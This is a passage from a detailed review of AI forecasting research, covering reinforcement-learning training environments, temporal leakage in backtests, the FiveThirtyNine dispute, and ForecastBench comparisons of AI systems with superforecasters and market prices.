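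Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. On a scale where always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. The trained model's errors also differed from those of other models, and it received 40% of the weight in the best-scoring combination.

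But Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, months past the end of the test period. The model could have learned facts in training that helped it answer the test questions, and Mantic doesn't report a check for this. A test on events after December 2025 would therefore be stronger evidence of better forecasting.

Both projects collected the evidence before training began, so training could not improve how the model searched for it. In earlier experiments of this kind, Levy found that performance stopped improving at a level that depended on how much evidence the model received. Trained models could at most match or slightly beat the best general-purpose models.

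### Forecast-Dojo and training models to search

Training a model to search requires an archive that it can query as if the forecast date were today. *Forecast-Dojo* (September 2026) provides one, with 18.8 million dated news articles and 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. The model can search for articles published up to the forecast date, read them in full and run calculations. It forecasts each event on three to ten dates, and the program scores each forecast immediately without showing the model the outcome. Unlike FutureSim, which also replays past news, *Forecast-Dojo* has every model forecast on the same dates.

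The 1,338 training events all opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, and the 230 test events between March and May 2026. The designers discarded events that spanned both periods, so no training outcome is later than a test forecast. The answer to one training event can still reveal the answer to another, and the problem is worse because the same event appears on several dates with the same answer.

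Access to the research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested, but none matched the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498, where the score is the sum of the squared errors for every possible answer and lower is better. The market might have scored better on an ordinary sample of events, because the designers removed events for which it already gave the correct answer a probability close to 100%.

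*AlphaBet* uses this environment to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search as well as forecast. It rewards the forecast for each date separately, using GRPO without the division. The results on the 230 test events, with several forecasts for each, were:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| With OpenForecaster's training method | 42.8% | 0.765 |
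| With Murphy's note-taking method, no training | 45.8% | 0.671 |
| *AlphaBet*, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| *AlphaBet*, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no special training | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Training on one date per event did about as well as Murphy's method, which doesn't change the model. Using several dates per event improved the result, especially for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed. Repeating events therefore helped overall here, even if some answers leaked between dates.

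Training with OpenForecaster's method made the Brier score slightly worse, though the difference is small relative to the uncertainty. The method trains the model on articles chosen in advance, and the trained model used its research tools less often, 8.3 times per forecast compared with 12.4 before training. The method improved the score on FutureX questions from 0.612 to 0.583, but *AlphaBet* did better, at 0.528.

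*AlphaBet* separated the effects of better searching and better judgment by saving the articles that the original and trained models had found and giving each set to several models. Every model forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model forecast better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model was also better by 0.035 with no articles, so some of its advantage came from better default forecasts or from facts it had learned in training.

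Levy's essay describes a similar experiment with the larger model DeepSeek V3.1, using archived web pages, old versions of Wikipedia articles and date-limited financial data. To save money, Levy allowed as few as three tool calls per forecast during training, and the model still did well when allowed ten in testing. On 100 Metaculus questions, its Brier score kept improving as Levy spent more on training, up to several thousand dollars. One version entered live Metaculus tournaments in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, which is some evidence that skills learned on archived news carry over to real forecasting. Levy considers the model less accurate than the best systems, which combine several models with more elaborate research.

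## Testing on past events, and how the answers leak in

Many of the results above come from backtests, which are repeatable and avoid the wait of a live evaluation. A developer can run the same questions with and without a new search tool and see immediately whether the tool helps. Nobody could repeat a live test exactly, because the news and market prices would have changed. The drawback of backtests is temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. This can happen even if the model never reads an article published after that date.

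### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher collecting resolved questions in 2025 might include this one, because her death in 2022 resolved it to No. But it could not have resolved to Yes by 2025, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out, a model can therefore infer the answer from the date of the test, without using any information about her health.

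Questions with distant deadlines can reveal their answers just by appearing in a test of resolved questions. Halawi and colleagues tested their system on questions that had resolved by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was Yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this test had resolved early, as had at least 10% in a 2025 dataset called PROPHET. If the 3.8% were otherwise of average difficulty, answering them all perfectly would have improved the system's Brier score by about 0.007, much less than the 0.030 by which it trailed the crowd. But many comparisons between newer systems depend on differences smaller than 0.007.

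To prevent this leak, researchers can keep only questions whose answer they could have confirmed by the day of the test, whatever it was. They could use the Starship question once its deadline of 30 April 2023 had passed, but they would have to wait until 2026 to use the Queen Elizabeth question.

Questions written from later news contain other shortcuts. On one set of yes/no questions a language model had generated from daily news, even weak classifiers were more than 80% accurate. Generating questions from news also misses some that people would have asked beforehand. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn. Someone could reasonably have asked that question in 2024, and the answer, $0, would have surprised most forecasters. A backtest built from news may therefore contain fewer such surprises than the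 real future.

### Search results from the future

Search engines let users restrict results by date, but the restriction is unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, and an old article may appear beside comments or links to current news.

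Some systems filter out any article that contains information from after the forecast date. Such a filter misses some of these articles, and it can also introduce bias. Suppose an article from March predicts that a bill will fail, and in June the publisher adds a note that it passed. A person forecasting in April might have believed the wrong prediction, but the filter removes the whole article, so the model isn't given the misleading evidence.

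Archived copies of pages solve the dating problem, but the search engine may still rank them using later information. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous worldwide during the Covid-19 pandemic. The institute might have ranked highly anyway, so the example only suggests that hindsight affected the ranking. If hindsight does affect it, a model can pick up what later became important from which pages rank highly, even if all the pages are old. A plain keyword search avoids this, as does a ranking model trained before the forecast date, though the articles they find may be less useful.

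### Knowledge beyond the stated cutoff

OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and the model's responses normally denied any knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Officials had announced the meeting only a week before it took place. The date might have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, but other evidence below also suggests that the training data included later events.

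Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to support backtests. The date may cover only the main training text, not the examples of preferred answers that developers collect later. A chatbot's standing instructions can also contain recent facts. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. Using only events after the model's release is safer still, provided the developer doesn't update the instructions.

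### The dispute over FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine that gave GPT-4o a news search and detailed instructions for forecasting. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng et al., 2024) reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. The paper described matching the crowd as superhuman because crowds usually beat individual forecasters. It also reported that the bot did poorly on very recent events and sometimes gave inconsistent probabilities.

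The bot led by 0.7 percentage points, or about one question, so the test showed a tie at best. The result also depended on two safeguards, the October 2023 cutoff and a date limit on the search, and critics soon found problems with both.

In the discussion below the announcement on the forum LessWrong, *AI forecasting bots incoming* (2024), one reader tested the date limit by searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of one of the test questions, and excluding pages from after 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. After one of the developers replied, the reader checked the code again and confirmed that it did look for tags showing when a page was last updated, but still doubted that these tags were reliable. Another commenter, the writer Gwern Branwen, argued that even unaltered pages would leak answers, because articles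 that had made correct predictions would rank higher afterwards.

The cutoff was a separate problem. Danny Halawi, who had led the 2024 system described earlier, found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson's election as speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake that November. Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and a forecaster who always says 50%.

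Halawi's test can't show how much leakage inflated the original result, because it used different questions and a different score. One commenter noted that it also needed an independent check. But it is better evidence of the bot's ability than the original test, because the answers were less likely to be in GPT-4o's training data. Some of the bot's weaknesses were visible without knowing how any question resolved. For example, it gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance before 2040.

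FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) criticised this announcement and three other papers. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. FutureSearch objected that FiveThirtyNine beat the crowd only after a final adjustment to its probabilities, and asked whether the crowd would have won with the same adjustment. It later withdrew a separate claim about how the bot's developers had calculated the human score. Another of the papers tested whether models and people were equally accurate, but allowed a difference of 0.081 in Brier score. The human crowd had scored 0.19, so a forecaster who always said 50%, which scores 0.25, would have counted as equally accurate.

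FutureSearch proposed calling a system superhuman only if it consistently beats the crowd on many randomly chosen questions from a good forecasting platform. Metaculus invited the bot's developers to enter its live tournament and offered to pay for running the model. But claims based on backtests continued. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that the papers claiming to beat superforecasters relied on questions that had already resolved.

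### A misleading check for memorised answers

The usual check for memorisation compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model did much better on the earlier questions, testers suspect it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate memorisation when there is none.

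Researchers tested five leading models without search tools on questions from Karger and colleagues' ForecastBench. For each model, they used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its training cutoff, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. They compared each model's Brier score with the crowd's, then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061.

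A model legitimately has more information about times close to its training cutoff. A model trained on text up to December has information about which bills are before parliament in January, but by August much of it is out of date. Leakage also improves scores on earlier questions, so a gap between scores on earlier and later questions could come from either cause.

More data can't separate them. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff. It might have scored 0.12 without any leakage, or it might honestly have scored 0.20 and gained 0.08 from remembered answers. In general,

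measured score = honest score − improvement from leakage,

and the test reveals only the left-hand side. The honest score could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1, so the improvement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. Adding questions makes the 0.12 more precise but does nothing to narrow that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is clean either, because leakage may have compensated for harder questions in the earlier period.

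### How much a partial leak is worth

A model may also have only a vague memory of an event, or may have read later articles that hint at the outcome. Zhang and Stadie describe such a leak as moving the forecast part of the way from its honest value *h* towards the outcome *y* (1 or 0):

forecast = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

Here *w* is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the model simply gives the answer. The remaining error is (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*). The Brier score squares it, so the leak improves the score by

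(*h* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*).

The table works this out for an honest forecast of 0.6 on an event that does not happen.

| Share of the way to the truth (*w*) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Moving a forecast halfway to the truth produces three-quarters of the full gain, so a model can score much better without having memorised the answers. The gain also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. If it had been 0.1 instead of 0.6, even a complete leak would have improved the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore distorts scores most on questions with surprising outcomes, and the percentage of leaked questions in a test is a poor measure of the distortion.

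### Two ways to measure leakage

Since the scores alone are not enough, Zhang and Stadie use outside information. Their first method is to check whether forecasts suddenly get worse at a known training cutoff. Legitimate background knowledge should become less useful gradually as events get further from the training data, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there is evidence of leakage. The size of the drop measures leakage only for events near the cutoff, and it can understate that leakage if the outcome was already obvious or if recent news had not yet made it into the training data.

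The second method uses a control model that has not seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test scores 0.05 better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, and the control scores 0.04 better on the same earlier questions. The control's 0.04 difference can't come from leakage, so the estimated leakage in the tested model is 0.01. This works only if performance without leakage changes over time in the same way for both models. A control that is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes the estimate too high.

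They deliberately created leakage to validate the methods. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Both copies therefore gained recent knowledge, but only one learned the answers. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

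For questions with no documents, the two copies had almost the same Brier score. One document improved the score of the copy that learned the answers by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, perhaps because the model was slower to learn outcomes to which it had assigned low probabilities.

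The contaminated copy also showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy. But the average gain from leaked answers was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were No, so the contaminated copy learned to lean towards No, which made its forecasts worse on later questions and the jump larger. A jump is therefore good evidence of a leak, but subtracting it from a model's score would not reliably correct for the leak.

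### What the audit of leading models found

Zhang and Stadie first compared four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with controls that had different cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. They then used GPT-5 as a control for five models that had seemed to leak under the usual check, and again found no significant leakage. The choice of control matters, however. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the leakage estimate for one of the five to 0.055.

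A more closely matched comparison used ForecastBench's stored forecasts from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, which were made before the outcomes were known. Relative to those forecasts, GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with an uncertainty range of 0.057 to 0.124. The estimate relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The jump is larger than any of the apparent jumps at dates with no cutoff, but those reached 0.048, so some of it could be noise.

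The negative results do not rule out small leaks, because the tests could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. In the backtest by Alur and colleagues, the difference between their system and the median superforecaster was 0.0034. Leakage too small for these tests to detect could therefore change which of two forecasters looks better. The tests also cover only what a model remembers, so a system with a search tool needs separate checks for leaks through search.

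Asking models directly about past outcomes may be a more sensitive test of memory. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means no ability to tell strong quarters from weak ones. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have remembered, so a score above 0.5 does not prove memory. They therefore compared seven modern models with versions of a small model, each trained only on text from before the quarter being tested. Six of the seven did significantly better. They could not detect any benefit from this memory in actual growth forecasts, but with only 50 quarters of data, the test could detect a reduction in error only if it was at least about 9% to 13%.

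### FutureSim

FutureSim, the replay of past news mentioned earlier, avoids most of these leaks by design. Goel and colleagues begin the replay on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions that resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. An AI agent can search the news up to the current simulated day, add or change forecasts, and move to the next day. About 244,000 new articles arrive during the replay, adding to 7.1 million older ones. When a question resolves, the agent learns the answer and can use it to improve its other forecasts.

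All articles come from a stored archive because Goel and colleagues found date errors in a commercial search service. The agent can run programs and keep notes, but it has no internet access and can't open folders with later articles. The Qwen3 model that helps rank search results is from 2025, so it could not have learned which events would matter in 2026.

The agent answers each question in short free text and can divide its probability among up to five answers. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. Giving 60% to the right answer and 20% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.80. Giving 60% to a wrong answer and nothing to the right one scores 1 − (0.6² + 1²) = −0.36. Making no forecast scores 0.

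GPT-5.5 did best, and by the end its top answer was correct on about 25% of the questions. With their standard software, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by not answering. Adding forecasting guidelines and a structured memory raised their scores above zero.

Because every run can start from the same day with the same news, the team could test one change at a time. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9% when no new articles arrived. It rose to 31.2% when the model considered each question separately on the day before it resolved, with all the news up to then. The model had access to the same news by the end of the normal replay, so it apparently failed to revise many of its forecasts when it should have. Replacing the model's own searches with a single query halved the 31.2% accuracy. In another experiment,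 every agent started with Qwen's poor initial forecasts, and none improved enough to reach a score of zero.

Some leaks remain in FutureSim. Its questions, like others written from news, are nearly always about something that happened. DeepSeek lost points by forecasting outcomes such as "no new appointment", which would often be sensible for a real future event but are rarely correct here. The first questions also resolved only weeks after GPT-5.5's stated cutoff, without the gap that Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend. The jump that Zhang and Stadie found is somewhat reassuring because it fits a cutoff in December 2025 and not a later one.

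### Steps for a defensible backtest

These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose a test period that starts several months after the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison, or after its release if enough questions remain.
2. Drop every question that could have resolved only one way by the day of the test. Then give the remaining questions to a simple classifier with no access to news. If it does well, the wording probably reveals the answers.
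3. Store dated copies of the articles and block all other internet access. Rank the articles by keyword or with a model trained before the test period.
4. Settle the instructions and any final adjustments on older questions. Goel and colleagues developed their improved agent on questions from May to August 2025, before running it on those from 2026.
5. Record the crowd forecast or market price at the same moment as the model's forecast, and report the difference.
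6. Repeat the test over separate periods, each with its own forecast dates.
7. If the test must include events from before a model's cutoff, choose a clean control before seeing the results. Report the estimated leakage with its uncertainty, and the smallest leak the test could have detected.
8. Before claiming that a system matches or beats people, run the final version on questions that nobody can answer yet.

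## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters and market prices

ForecastBench, a live evaluation that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since July 2024, is the main source for the claim that AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters. The claim depends on how the institute compares forecasters who answered different questions and on how much of a good score comes from market prices that the forecasters could see.

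### Rounds, questions and leaderboards

Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, written from templates. One from the same round was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later.

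Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to generate each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, because surveying people takes time. AI developers receive the set only 24 hours before the deadline. Each market question comes with the market price from the day the set was generated, so the price is ten days old on the due date.

The institute keeps three leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models given a simple prompt, without tools or market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows market prices, search tools, fine-tuning and combinations of models. It gives market and dataset questions equal weight. A new entry joins the tournament leaderboard after 50 days, when enough of its questions have resolved. Until then, it appears on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

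The human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the participants could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the team scored the median forecast.

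The superforecasters clearly won that round, with a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had seen the market prices, and without them it scored 0.136. Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on market questions that were still open by their distance from the latest crowd forecast. This favours anyone who agrees with the crowd, but the superforecasters still beat Claude on market questions, scoring 0.074 compared with its 0.107.

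### Adjusting for difficulty

The newest AI systems have never answered the same questions as the superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) adjusts for this by estimating each question's difficulty and subtracting it from the Brier score.

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01, which gives an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

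Dataset questions have no market price, so the estimate relies on models that answered both older and newer questions. For example, if a model scored 0.20 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.15 on a later set, and was equally good both times, the later questions were easier by 0.05. A new system that scores 0.10 on the later set would probably have scored about 0.15 on the superforecasters' questions. In practice, a series of models from different periods links the older questions to the newer ones.

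This method can make later questions look harder than they are because models' knowledge goes out of date, which would make newer systems look better than they are. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff.

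The leaderboard then converts the adjusted scores to the Brier Index, where higher is better. For market questions the formula is

index = 100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*)),

where *A* is the forecaster's average adjusted score and *C* is the average difficulty of all the market questions. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so *A* was −0.0173. *C* was 0.0769, which gives an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

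Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in March 2026, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. A forecaster who always gave 70.6% to whatever happened would get an index of 70.6. They first described the index as strictly proper, but readers pointed out that it isn't, because on a single question it rewards forecasts of 0% or 100%. The problem shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the best strategy is already close to reporting one's true beliefs. ForecastBench averages hundreds of scores before taking the square root, so the index gives the same ranking as the adjusted Brier score.

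### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' progress and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an uncertainty range from December 2025 to January 2028.

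By January 2026 the gap was 0.017, and the best AI systems were entries from Cassi and xAI. In March the superforecasters led by 70.6 to 67.9 on the new index, and Kučinskas and colleagues projected parity in May 2027. The change of scale accounted for two months of that delay, because steady progress in Brier scores is not a straight line on the index.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely reached parity with superforecasters, earlier than projected. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this more significant than success on dataset questions, because market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

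The change on market questions looks odd when measured by the published index. The April figures below come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and the August figures come from Dominus. The adjusted scores for April are calculated from the formula, using the value of *C* at that time.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
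| Leading AI system, index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted Brier score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Leading AI system, adjusted Brier score | +0.002 | −0.022 |

The superforecasters' index fell, even though their 2024 forecasts had not changed, because newer questions were harder for the market and this raised *C* by 37% in four months. The rise in *C* also hid most of the AI systems' progress. In April the leading system was slightly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and by August Cassi's system was more accurate than the market price by 0.022. The two AI scores come from different sets of questions, so some of the improvement may be luck.

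The institute tested whether each system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time.

These tests did not detect a difference, but they do not show that none exists. With a p-value of 0.14, the superforecasters could still be somewhat better. Half of their total score depends on only 57 resolved market questions, so the tests could miss even a fairly large difference.

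The institute also warns that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that scores may shift as more questions resolve. It says the overlapping uncertainty ranges are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears to have published no results from it by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written in November after conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July post as the evidence from ForecastBench.

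### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment answered the parity claim within days. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its first objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from July 2024. The score's age matters less for whether AI has reached superforecasters' 2024 level, provided the difficulty adjustment works. But the old score can't show how today's superforecasters would do, especially if they now use AI.

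Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", with little updating. This is less accurate for the second half of the 2024 round, when they could discuss every question. But the round did last only nine days and averaged eight forecasts per question, whereas Good Judgment's most basic commercial service has at least 16 forecasters per question, who update as news arrives. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum copy of *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the humans have an advantage because the benchmark compares single models with the median of a group. This applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

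Another objection is that some of the market questions are really dataset questions. Good Judgment argues that forecasters can answer two of them from sports and climate databases: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Other market questions fit the institute's description better, such as one about casualties in hostilities between India and Pakistan.

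Superforecasters had raised related doubts in a February 2026 survey by the institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who warned that, with new AI entries every two weeks, an entry would eventually pass the human score by chance. The median superforecaster in the survey still expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033).

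Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had reported in October that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. The July post does not discuss whether the newer systems do the same.

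As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave the cut a 100% probability, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at first below 90%. But the Federal Reserve schedules only eight decisions a year, and raising a correct forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006. The test was also a backtest, although the newspaper took precautions against leakage.

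Later, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the market across 16 races. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would stay ahead whoever won it. They scored better partly because they were more confident in the Democratic candidates in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won. Results in different states tend to move together, so 16 races provide less evidence than 16 unrelated questions would.

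Good Judgment also points to the lead of Metaculus's Pro forecasters over bots, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that this lead had become too small to distinguish from chance.

### The score for copying the price

Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to measure how much forecasters add beyond the market price. Dominus first calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged.

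Someone who submitted the market price from the due date would have the same Brier score as the market on every question. Their average adjusted score *A* would be zero, and with *C* at 0.0769 their index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.26. But the price in the prompt is ten days older and therefore less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Copying the older price therefore gives an *A* of about 0.0076:

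index = 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.93.

The table compares this with other scores on market questions. The institute runs the baseline models itself, with and without the market price in the prompt.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
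| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price in the prompt, the baseline models did hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they improved greatly, but they would have done better by copying the price exactly. Of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price.

The superforecasters had the same prices. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Copying the price in the prompt would have scored 70.93. The superforecasters and Cassi both scored well above that, so copying alone can't explain their results. Cassi's system might have looked up newer prices, but even copying the price on the due date would have scored only 72.26.

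Dominus then checked whether these leads could be due to luck, using the 527 entries, including the superforecasters, that had at least 50 resolved market questions each. For each entry, Dominus repeatedly resampled the questions to estimate the uncertainty in its adjusted score. After correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

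Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price the forecasters "were shown", but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is harder to match. A forecaster who copied the older price on enough questions would also count as significantly worse than the due-date price. Many of the entries are old or simple models, so the figure of 442 is weak evidence about the best current systems.

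The correction matters because 527 tests will produce some impressive results by chance. Dominus had 90 entries left after setting aside those that were clearly worse than the market. If none of these 90 were better than the market, about two would still appear to be, and two did. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, with a p-value of 0.017.

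Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard before anyone knew their scores. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for doing well on the same leaderboard. Results on questions that Cassi forecast after July would be a fairer test.

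This is consistent with the parity claim. The institute tested whether AI systems and superforecasters differ on market and dataset questions together, while Dominus tested whether each forecaster beats the market on market questions. If Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the price by around 0.02, they are level with each other, even if there are too few questions to be sure that either beats the market.

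Dominus also examined whether the superforecasters had an easier set of questions. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a set with many uncertain prices could make whoever answered it look more skilled than they are. Correcting for this improved the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006. The difficulty adjustment therefore seems fairly robust on market questions, despite the two years between the human and AI forecasts.

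### Information beyond the price

A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much of this information models' forecasts contain in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), using 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. The group first fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then added a model's forecast and measured how much the logarithmic score improved.

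Adding even a useless forecast improves the fit slightly, by about 1/(2*N*) on average for *N* questions. That is 0.002 with 250 questions but 0.018 with 28, roughly the number a typical superforecaster answered. After subtracting this expected improvement, Vaticinus found that the models improved the score by only 0.001 on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters improved it by 0.091 in their one round.

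On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters improved the forecast by 0.084, while the 2024 models made it worse by 0.003. The uncertainty range for the difference is 0.004 to 0.177, so the superforecasters' advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Some of that advantage may come from newer information. The superforecasters could follow ten more days of news and price changes, while many of the models had no access to news. The superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.087 on these questions, compared with 0.131 for the market price that Vaticinus used, apparently the one in the prompts. Dominus reports a score of 0.100 for the price on the due date, on almost the same questions. The superforecasters' lead over the market therefore shrinks by more than half when the newer price is used.

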